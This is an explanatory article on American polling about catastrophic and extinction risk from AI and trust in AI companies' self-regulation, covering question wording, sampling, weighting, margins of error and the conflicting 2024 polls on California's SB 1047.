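# Public Opinion on Catastrophic Risk from AI and on Whether AI Companies Can Regulate Themselves

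## How do polls measure belief in an AI catastrophe?

Since 2023, pollsters have regularly asked people whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and whether they trust the companies that build it to regulate themselves. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of an event that kills or harms very many people. The most extreme kind is extinction risk, the chance that AI ends the human species. Both ideas reached a wide public in the months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Polling grew quickly. By September, the research group AI Impacts had counted about 28 good-quality American surveys on AI that year (*US public opinion on AI, September 2023*, 2023).

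From 18 to 21 July 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,001 US voters online for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new think tank. AIPI's August announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, reported that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event and 76% believed it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. It also reported that 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, 72% preferred to slow AI development down, and 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. Axios's *Exclusive poll* reported that 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% opposed one. The other 30% were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

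The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) printed two different figures for the catastrophe question, 83% in the headline of its release and 86% in the text. The correct figure is 86%, based on the poll's topline, the document that gives its exact questions and overall percentages. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that AI Impacts updated until January 2024, reproduces the results question by question. There, 28% of respondents thought it extremely likely that AI "could accidentally cause a catastrophic event", 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, while 7% chose "not at all". The three "likely" answers add up to 86%. Rounding could change that total by at most 1.5 points, and sampling error cannot explain the gap because both figures describe the same 1,001 people. The origin of the 83% figure is unknown, but AIPI still had it on its homepage in late 2026.

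The makeup of the 86% matters more than the three-point slip. It includes the third of the sample who said only "somewhat likely", and without them the figure is 53%. The scale, as AI Impacts recorded it, also had no option between "somewhat" and "not at all", so voters who thought the chance was small but real had to overstate or deny it.

Two other claims in the release also need careful reading. The 76% who "believe" that AI could threaten humanity's existence were answering a question about how concerned they were (24% extremely, 19% very, 33% somewhat). AIPI also compared the 72% who wanted to slow development with "just 8%" who wanted to speed it up, but the 8% comes from a different question, which YouGov asked after presenting some brief arguments and which split 82% to 8%. On the question that produced the 72%, 12% wanted to speed development up. Axios repeated the mismatched figures,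 while the Washington Examiner gave the correct pair in *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*. These errors don't reverse any result, but they show that even a sponsor can describe its own numbers carelessly, and every error about what respondents had been asked made the finding sound firmer.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) campaigns for regulation. In the same release, it complained that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", promised to fill that role, and spoke of using public feeling to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Its homepage now describes its work as "independent research", but a 2026 fundraising page gives its mission as "to channel public concern into effective governance". AIPI discloses that its director, Daniel Colson, also runs a separate lobbying group, the AI Policy Network. YouGov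 did the interviewing, so there is no particular reason to think the sample is worse than YouGov's others. A sponsor's influence comes through the choice of questions, their wording and the figures that go into the headline.

### Six kinds of question

Polls on this subject measure six different things, which news reports often conflate. The examples in the table are all from 2023. They come from AIPI and YouGov, from the news agency Reuters with the pollster Ipsos, and from the research group Rethink Priorities. AI Impacts recorded all the answers.

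| What it measures | Sample question | Who asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Could AI's uncontrollable effects be harmful enough to put humankind's future at risk? | Reuters/Ipsos, May | 61% yes |
| Likelihood | What is the probability that AI leads to human extinction by 2100? | Rethink Priorities, June | Median answer 15% |
| Worry | How concerned are you about AI causing human extinction? | YouGov, April | 46% concerned, 40% not |
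| Priority | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | YouGov for AIPI, July | 70% agree, 11% disagree |
| Trust | "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry" | YouGov for AIPI, July | 82% agree, 13% disagree |
| Policy | Do you support a federal agency to regulate the use of AI? | YouGov for AIPI, July | 56% support, 14% oppose |

Because the Reuters/Ipsos question used the word "could", someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand can honestly say yes, and so can someone who puts it at one in two. To tell them apart, a pollster has to ask how likely disaster is, and specify a period and a threshold for harm. Rethink Priorities estimated in April 2023 that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The threshold matters as much as the period. The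 AIPI poll gave no number of deaths for a "catastrophic event", at least in the wording that AI Impacts recorded, so one voter may have pictured a failed power grid and another the end of civilisation. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, was stricter in an older questionnaire, *Appendix B*. It defined a "global risk" as something that could do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population, and asked respondents separately how likely each risk was and how large its impact would be.

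People's concern about a catastrophe does not closely track how likely they think it is. YouGov usually asks how concerned people are, "if at all", about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", as it did in a November 2023 survey of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). A person can be concerned about a possibility while thinking it remote, and many evidently are. When YouGov asked in April 2023 about several ways the human race might end, about 70% of people who never use AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, as were about 70% of those who use them fairly often. Yet only 51% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that the human race would end, from any cause, in the next thousand years. People who say they are concerned when asked may also not worry much in daily life. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life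 about the negative effects of AI, 71% said only a little or not at all.

The priority question uses the wording of the May 2023 statement, and people can agree with it without being worried about extinction or thinking it likely. Someone who thinks extinction very improbable may still want governments to guard against it, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. Respondents can also agree without ranking AI above other issues. In 2023, fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem, according to polling cited by AI Impacts. That polling measures salience, or how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. AIPI acknowledged in its own release that AI was "less salient" than other topics.

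Distrust of executives is a judgement about people and their incentives. A voter can hold it without thinking about catastrophe, perhaps after years of dealing with social media companies. It also does not commit anyone to a remedy. In the AIPI poll, 82% agreed that executives can't be trusted to self-regulate, but 56% supported a federal agency, so at least 26% of the sample distrusted executives without supporting the agency. Some of them may have doubted the government too, since 72% of respondents in an Ipsos poll that June did not trust it to regulate AI.

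Support for one policy is weak evidence of support for a stricter one. AIPI published the policy results separately, in *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes*. In that poll, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 65% supported making developers show that advanced models are safe before releasing them, but only about half supported a legally enforced pause on research.

### Samples, weights and the margin of error

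All of the AIPI percentages come from people who had volunteered to take surveys. YouGov keeps an opt-in panel of such volunteers and selects respondents from it who together resemble the population. *Daily Survey* (2023), a YouGov poll about ChatGPT, describes the method, which YouGov calls sample matching. YouGov first draws a random sample from a large government survey, balanced by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration. Then it looks in its panel for members who match the people in that sample.

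Pew Research Center uses a probability sample. It recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random from across the country, so nearly every adult has some chance of being invited. Panel members still answer online. Pew surveyed 11,201 adults about AI this way less than two weeks after YouGov finished polling for AIPI. Pew's results also describe a different population, since they cover all adults while AIPI's cover voters.

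Neither kind of sample exactly matches the country's population, so pollsters weight the responses, counting some people more than others. If people without a college degree make up half of the respondents but 60% of voters, each of them counts 1.2 times and each graduate 0.8 times. YouGov weighted the AIPI poll by gender, age, race and ethnicity, education and region, and took account of how people had voted in 2020, according to EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023). Weighting can only correct for characteristics that the pollster measures and has population figures for. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and politics, weighting by YouGov's list of characteristics won't correct for that.

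The margin of error covers something narrower: the range within which chance in sampling would place a result 95 times in 100. Suppose that exactly half of all voters hold some view, and that a pollster picks 1,001 of them at random, again and again. The share holding the view will vary from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1001), or about 1.6 points. Ninety-five samples in 100 land within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth, so

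margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1001) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

Pollsters calculate the margin of error for an even split because that gives the widest margin. For a result of 86%, the same formula gives about 2.1 percentage points.

YouGov reported a margin of error of 3.3 points for the AIPI poll, compared with 3.1 for an unweighted sample of the same size. The difference is what one would expect from weighting, which increases random error by making the result depend more on some people's answers than on others'. It implies a design effect (the factor by which weighting increases the variance) of about 1.13, so the 1,001 interviews carried roughly as much information as 880 unweighted ones.

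Weighting often widens the margin of error by more than this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel in June and July 2026 and reported a design effect of 1.67, which widens the margin from 2.7 points to 3.48. AIPI's June 2026 poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), had 1,007 respondents, almost the same number as in 2023, but its margin was 4.2 points, about what 540 unweighted interviews would give. AIPI had by then switched to panels from another supplier and was giving less weight to people who failed attention checks, which may explain part of the difference. Some pollsters don't adjust the margin for weighting. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, reports a margin of 2.2 points, exactly what the formula for an unweighted sample gives.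 The firm weighted its sample, so the true margin is larger.

The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, which an opt-in panel does not provide. Ipsos therefore reports a "credibility interval" for its online polls, which was plus or minus 3.6 points for the 1,120 adults in *What the Future* (2023). Most other firms still report a margin of error and rely on matching and weighting to approximate a random sample. Neither figure includes errors that come from the wording of a question or from who agrees to take part, and in polls about AI those can be much larger than three points. The margin hardly matters for a result like 82% to 13%, but it is important for small groups within a poll and for changes over time. The margin on the difference between two polls the size of AIPI's is about 4.7 points, so a rise from 50% to 54% could easily be due to chance.

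### What self-regulation means

Self-regulation means that companies set, apply and enforce their own safety rules, and no outside body can compel them. In AI it takes two main forms.

On 21 July 2023, the last day of YouGov's interviews for AIPI, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies. The companies promised, among other things, to test their systems before release, to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) and to report publicly what their systems can do and where people should not use them.

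In a safety framework, a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and sets out the safeguards it will have in place before it releases a model with those capabilities. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Unless a law makes the framework binding, the company that wrote it also judges its own compliance and can rewrite it.

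AIPI's 2023 statement mentioned neither form. It was about executives, and it left respondents to interpret "self-regulate". A few days later, Ipsos asked about the White House commitments directly and got quite a different result. AI Impacts records that 48% agreed that they trusted the companies to keep their commitment to develop AI responsibly, and 42% disagreed. Both polls can be right, because people can expect a company to do a particular thing it has just promised the White House and still not want it to write its own rules. In the Ipsos poll, 71% wanted Congress to turn the commitments into law. But both pollsters also asked people to agree or disagree with a one-sided statement, and some respondents tend to agree with any statement they are given, which is known as acquiescence. That would have inflated distrust in AIPI's poll and trust in Ipsos's.

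Later questionnaires are better on this point. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), the campaign group Demand Progress asked whether people "trust or distrust" AI companies to give safety enough priority. In *AI Toplines* (2026), AIPI described self-regulation explicitly, contrasting "company-led safety standards", which companies would write, follow and check themselves, with standards that the federal government would set and check.

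## How many people think AI could cause a catastrophe?

Most American adults worry that AI could threaten human survival, though far fewer expect it to destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

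Quinnipiac, a university in Connecticut, normally polls by telephone. In May 2026, its interviewers called landlines and cell phones at random and spoke to 1,316 adults in English or Spanish (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The poll therefore has a probability sample, unlike the online panels used in most polls on this subject, although many people never answer calls from strangers.

Politico, a news site, commissioned a question with more answer options, which the London firm Public First put to 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, adds that 15% saw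 a small risk and 7% none. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) also puts those two answers at 22% combined. That leaves about 15% who gave no opinion.

The reports differ on what the 17% who answered "almost certain" meant. Landymore writes that they are almost certain AI *could* wipe everyone out, while Sputnik writes that they think it almost certainly *will*. Someone can be sure that AI could do this and still think it very unlikely to happen, so the 17% may include people who are certain only that the danger exists. Two other issues have little effect on the result. The top three answers add up to 63%, which the English-language reports round up to "about two-thirds", and Public First's margin of error of 2.2 points appears to ignore weighting, which would make it slightly too small.

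The poll also came at an unusual time. In the days before it, a researcher had left Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. The Express Tribune reports that about half of the respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% attributed the warnings to marketing.

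On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. This includes harms smaller than human extinction, such as an AI agent shutting down one hospital's computers. CBS News also found more pessimism than optimism about AI, although people were hopeful about scientific advances.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, at least 20% of adults were concerned about human survival but did not expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Overall, 73% were concerned about survival, while 53% expected more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm. The day-to-day figures had barely changed since Quinnipiac's previous AI poll in March.

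### Misuse by people or AI acting on its own

When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents, which could act against people without being told to. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% had no opinion.

So the 73% figure is a poor measure of how many people fear rogue AI. The 33% of adults who chose autonomous agents make up at most 45% of those concerned about human survival (33 out of 73). Because 73% and 52% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of all adults were concerned about survival but worried more about what people would do with AI. Some of them may have been thinking of engineered viruses or a war fought with AI weapons.

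The question shows how many people worry more about human misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own, but not how much more they worry. It therefore can't support the conclusion of Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. Someone who fears misuse only slightly more than autonomous AI counts the same as someone who fears misuse alone. The CBS News result suggests that many people fear both, since a majority worried about AI acting on its own when they did not have to choose.

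YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April about more specific dangers from AI. It showed each person ten possible harms, drawn at random from a list of 15. It asked about the end of the human race separately, at the end of the published questionnaire.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 18% |
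| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 23% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 28% |
| Help for criminal activities | 39% | 30% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 27% |

More than twice as many people were very concerned about weapons as about extinction, which fits Quinnipiac's finding on misuse. But the second-highest figure on the list was for a decline in human oversight, which is closer to the fear of autonomous AI. People evidently dislike machines making decisions without supervision, whether or not they think it could end in extinction. When YouGov asked whom they trusted more with decisions about deadly force, 53% chose US military leaders, 3% chose the military's AI systems, and 16% trusted both equally.

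### The trend since 2023

YouGov has the longest-running series of polls on extinction risk. Since April 2023, it has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are that AI will end the human race.

YouGov first put the question to 20,810 adults, of whom 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. They had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another about pausing AI development, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". These questions might have frightened some of them. After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. This time it left out the question about intelligence, moved the one about a pause to later in the survey and asked about AI alongside eight other threats. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. Again, 46% were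 very or somewhat concerned, so the earlier questions had probably not inflated the first result.

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell after April 2023, then rose again. MarketingProfs, a publication for marketers, reported the low point of 36%, from a survey of 1,110 adults. Concern then rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, as YouGov (2025) reported, but was still three points lower than in April 2023. By spring 2026, it had returned to about its April 2023 level.

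A typical survey has about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of nearly four points, so the margin on the difference between two surveys is about 5.4 points. The drop from 46% to 36% and the recovery from 36% to 45% are both too large to be chance, particularly the drop, because the 2023 figure came from a very large sample. The six-point rise in spring 2025 is only just larger than the margin, and the two-point rise after that could easily be noise.

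The share of people who are *not* concerned has also changed, from 40% in April 2023 to 47% in November 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,989 adults. The November figure assumes that the published percentages follow YouGov's usual order of answers. By spring 2026 the share had fallen to 38%, with another 18% unsure. Although the concerned share was only two points higher than in November 2023, concerned people had gone from being slightly outnumbered by unconcerned people to clearly outnumbering them.

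YouGov found that the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025. Concern about extinction hardly changed over that period. Pessimism reached 47% in June and was still at 46% in the spring of 2026. People seem to have become more pessimistic about AI for other reasons before more of them began to worry about extinction, although both series have too few points to establish the order firmly.

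Earlier questions in the spring 2026 poll may also have affected the result. People were asked about deepfakes, lost jobs and harmful weapons before the question on extinction, and a long list of dangers could have made them more worried. Changing the earlier questions made no difference in the two polls from April 2023, which is some evidence against this effect, but neither poll tested a list like this one.

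YouGov's newer *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) is informative here only for its split by ideology. It reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If about a quarter of American adults are liberals and moderates' views did not change, the increase among liberals would add nearly five points to the 2023 national figure, bringing it to around 50%. That would be the highest level in the series, though still far below Quinnipiac's 73%.

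### AI next to nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

When people compare AI with other threats to humanity, it ranks in the middle. In the smaller of its April 2023 polls, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. The shares who were at least somewhat concerned were:

| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
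| A pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% |

AI ranked lower when YouGov asked how likely each threat was to wipe out humanity. It came seventh of the nine, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 62% for an act of God. Yet fewer people were concerned about an act of God than about AI. Perhaps some believers do not worry about God ending humanity.

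A quarter of the sample was concerned about aliens, which is a useful baseline for judging concern about the other threats. It is easy to say you are "somewhat concerned", and one in ten respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine threats. That group would have added ten percentage points to AI's total regardless of what they thought about AI in particular. Another 17% were not concerned about any of the threats.

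Naming a cause also seems to increase concern. Earlier in the same poll, YouGov had asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43% were concerned. When asked about nuclear weapons, 66% were concerned, even though extinction by any cause is at least as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general claim that contains it. Something similar may have happened in 2026. YouGov surveyed 2,177 adult citizens from 18 February to 1 March and found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. About a month later, 45% were concerned that AI would. AI is a technology, so the first figure should have been at least as high. The gap is small enough to be chance, but concern was clearly no higher when the question covered every technology.

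In August 2025, YouGov (2025) also asked a stricter question, having 1,128 adult citizens choose up to three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth again with 16%, just above volcanoes and tsunamis at 15%.

The 16% measures how many people put AI among their main concerns, and it does not mean that fear of AI had collapsed since 2023. Respondents gave about two answers each on average, and someone very worried about AI could still have picked three other dangers. In 2023, respondents could say they were worried about every danger on the list, but AI ranked fifth both times.

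AI's rank also differs by party, mostly because of climate change. In the August 2025 survey, 56% of Democrats chose climate change, but only 12% of Republicans did, fewer than the 18% of Republicans who chose AI. The survey took place more than a year before the September 2026 polls, so AI may have moved up since.

### Why "some risk", "concerned" and "likely" give different shares

The 2026 results range from 17% to 78%, depending on which answers one counts. Much of that range could exist even if respondents agreed about the facts. For example, someone who puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5% sees some risk and may well be concerned, but would not call the outcome likely.

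| Answer | Poll | Share | Who could honestly give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a small risk | Politico, September 2026 | 78% | Almost anyone who does not rule it out |
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% | Someone who finds it improbable but terrible |
| At least a moderate risk | Politico, September 2026 | 63% | Someone for whom even a 5% or 10% chance is "moderate" |
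| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 45% | The same kind of person, but about a more definite outcome |
| Extinction from AI is likely | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% | Usually someone who puts the chance near or above half |
| Almost certain | Politico, September 2026 | 17% | Someone who expects it, or is sure that it *could* happen |

The Politico poll shows most clearly how the reported share depends on the cutoff, because the same 2,064 people answered the same question. An editor could truthfully report that 78% see a risk, 63% see at least a moderate one, 37% see a significant one or worse, or 17% are almost certain.

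"Concerned" is harder to interpret, because some people consider only how bad the outcome would be, while others also consider how likely they think it is.

Quinnipiac found 73% concerned and YouGov found 45%, partly because the questions were worded differently. Quinnipiac described AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asked about AI that *will* end the human race. Only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer, while 18% of YouGov's were not sure. Excluding these people changes the shares to about 74% and 54%, which accounts for roughly eight of the 28 points. The remaining 20 come from some mixture of wording, telephone versus online interviews, different samples and the months between the polls. Time alone probably explains only a small part. Even liberals, by far the more worried side in YouGov's September release, were at 61%, below Quinnipiac's figure for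 all adults.

The word "likely" is the strictest of the three but gives the least consistent results. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, in a poll that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity someday. Android Central reported that YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults online for that poll from 23 to 27 October. "Someday" sets no deadline, which makes it easier to agree. Rethink Priorities got much lower figures in 2023, when it specified periods of ten and 50 years. "Destroy humanity" can also mean less than extinction, such as the collapse of civilisation with some survivors.

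Another answer in the Yahoo poll gives a reason to treat the 53% with caution. According to Android Central, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". The two shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have thought both statements likely. The two views are compatible, since people could use a fairly limited AI to do enormous damage. But when YouGov asked five months later whether AI would become more intelligent than people, 54% thought it probably would or already had, and only 27% thought it unlikely. It is more plausible that some people call almost any statement about AI's future "somewhat likely" than that opinion changed so much in five months. If so, the 53% includes people who would also have called a more optimistic prediction likely.

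## How much do question wording and sampling change the answers?

In 2024, support for a California AI safety bill was 59% in July, 28% in August and 62% in September, in three polls of about a thousand people each. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, SB 1047, and the governor later vetoed it. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and some expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to test whether a model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and take reasonable care to prevent it. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a fine.

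The July figure comes from AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The firm Bold Decision ran the August poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill. Rosenblatt (2024) published the full questionnaire in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. AIPI then wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI reported the September result in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

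| | AIPI, 9 July | Bold Decision, 9–12 August | AIPI with Dean Ball, 13–14 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |
| Neither | 22% not sure | 26% neutral | 13% |
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions | Create a state agency to determine how AI models can be developed; make "small startup companies" pay possible fines of tens of millions of dollars | Require safety protocols, audits and certification; create a state board; let the attorney general sue |
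| Case for it | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Case against it | Red tape, "fear mongering", companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving and taking jobs and investment with them | More concentrated power in the AI industry, harm to open-source AI |
| Left out | The new regulator; the $100 million threshold | Safety tests; catastrophic harm; the $100 million threshold | The $100 million threshold; the size of the fines; companies leaving |

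Bold Decision's question mentioned an agency, fines and "state bureaucrats", but didn't tell respondents that the bill was about safety. Its reference to small startups was also misleading. Under the final text, fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. Fines of tens of millions were therefore possible, but mainly for companies that had spent over $100 million on a single model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists which developers the bill covered among the provisions that opponents had misdescribed.

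This was a push question, which gives one-sided information before asking for an opinion. A Democratic strategist with no ties to the bill also called it a push question when speaking to The American Prospect, a magazine, and was surprised that only 46% opposed the bill after reading the question. The Chamber replied that its wording came from the bill and pointed to the passages on penalties.

AIPI's July question also left out details, which favoured the bill. It mentioned liability only for catastrophic harm, although the bill at that time would also have let the state fine developers for violations that harmed nobody. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener narrowed the penalties in mid-August and dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The regulator was still in the bill when Bold Decision ran its poll, so Bold Decision was right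 to mention it, but AIPI's main question did not. When AIPI asked the same respondents about individual parts of the bill, 74% supported safety measures and 5% opposed them, but only 53% supported the new division and 13% opposed it.

### Could chance or timing explain the gap?

The gap in support between August and September is 34 points. Using the margins of error that the two pollsters reported, the margin on the difference is

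√(3.5² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.7 points.

Chance would almost never produce a gap seven times as large. Bold Decision's margin matches the formula for an unweighted sample, so it may be too small. But even if it were 5.2 points, the margin AIPI reported in July, the margin on the difference would be only 6.3 points.

The polls differed in other ways, and Wiener amended the bill between them. But an AIPI poll from 4 and 5 August helps to rule out timing as the explanation. It found 65% of California voters in favour and 25% against. Bold Decision began interviewing four days later, with the bill's text unchanged, and found support 37 points lower.

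Bold Decision also let people answer "neutral", and 26% did. If all of them had supported the bill, it would have had 54% support, still eight points below the September result. Among people who took a side, 38% supported the bill in Bold Decision's poll and 71% in the joint one.

Both firms interviewed likely voters online. Differences in who took part could account for some of the gap but are unlikely to explain all 34 points, so the rest probably came from what respondents read before answering. Neither pollster tested several versions on the same sample, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from mentioning startups, mentioning bureaucrats or leaving out the case for the bill. The threat of companies leaving can't explain the gap by itself, because AIPI's July respondents also read about it and 59% still supported the bill.

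### What the joint poll settles

Critics had accused AIPI of using wording to produce its majorities. Ball had no reason to describe the bill favorably, yet support was three points higher with a description he had agreed to than in AIPI's July poll. Supporters emphasized this result, and *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the joint poll an adversarial collaboration, meaning a study that people on opposite sides design together. The joint poll is good evidence that most California voters liked the bill when they read a short description with arguments from both sides.

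The 62% is much weaker evidence of what Californians thought before the interview. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so the figure mostly measures their first reaction to a paragraph about the bill. AIPI's July questionnaire did not ask whether they had heard of it, and Bold Decision asked only how much people had heard about AI in general, to which 87% answered "a lot" or "some".

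People's first answers can be weakly held. In July, AIPI found that 59% of respondents supported the bill right after reading about it. Later, only 47% of the same people said their representatives should vote for it, and 38% were unsure. AIPI then asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, apparently without a "not sure" option. Nearly everyone answered, and 60% chose "just right".

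The bill's lead also shrank during the joint poll. It led by 37 points on the first question. After reading more arguments, 54% of respondents agreed with its supporters and 28% with its opponents, a lead of 26 points. The lead fell to 15 points, 48% to 33%, when AIPI named some of the people on each side, including Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it. These were different questions, so the decline doesn't show that people changed their minds. But it suggests that a long public campaign could have made the contest much closer than the first result implies.

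A description can also be incomplete even when two experts agree on it. Ball and AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, chose concentration of power as the main argument against the bill. That objection is serious in AI policy debates, but voters may care more about jobs, which the first question did not mention.

Leaving out the case against a bill can also raise support. In the same week as the joint poll, YouGov asked 1,136 registered voters across the country about SB 1047 without giving any arguments against it. The Economic Security Project's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), commissioned by an advocacy group backing the bill, shows 78% in favour and 12% opposed. Support was 16 points higher than in the joint poll, although some of that gap could reflect differences between California and the rest of the country.

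The two sides also appeared to disagree about whether Californians wanted state regulation. Bold Decision found that 51% thought the federal level was best for AI safety policy, while 25% preferred the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress didn't act, and 34% wanted only the federal government to act. A voter could hold both views, preferring a federal law but accepting a state one if Congress does nothing.

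### Middle answers

Even pollsters with no stake in the result can change the results considerably by choosing whether to offer an answer between positive and negative. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Max Roser (2026) compared five recent American surveys for the statistics site Our World in Data, all of which used probability samples. All five found more people negative about AI than positive, but the sizes of the groups varied a great deal. The table combines some of those surveys with two others.

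| Poll, 2026 unless stated | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March: more harm or more good? | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| Pew, February: effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Pew, June: more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May: more harm or more good? | Nearly 40% | About half | 9% |
| Ipsos, undated: effect on society today | 35% | A majority | 10% |

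The February figures are from Pew Research Center, and the last row is from Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* gives Gallup's negative share, and the middle share is the remainder.

The questions in Quinnipiac's poll and Pew's June survey were both about daily life. The negative share differs by only three points, but the positive share is 34% in Quinnipiac's poll and 9% in Pew's. Middle answers seem to attract mainly people who would otherwise lean towards optimism, perhaps because few of them feel strongly. The ratio of negative to positive answers therefore depends partly on the answer options, and is less than two to one in Quinnipiac's poll but nearly six to one in Pew's.

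A "not sure" option lets people say that they have no opinion. Eileen Yam of Pew told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the percentage choosing it on some AI questions is in the high teens to low twenties. When a pollster removes the option, those people have to choose another answer. YouGov's SB 1047 poll offered "not sure" on the first question, and 10% chose it. The next question asked whether the governor should sign or reject the bill, without a "not sure" option. 80% said sign and 20% said reject, which was two points more support and eight points more opposition than on the first question.

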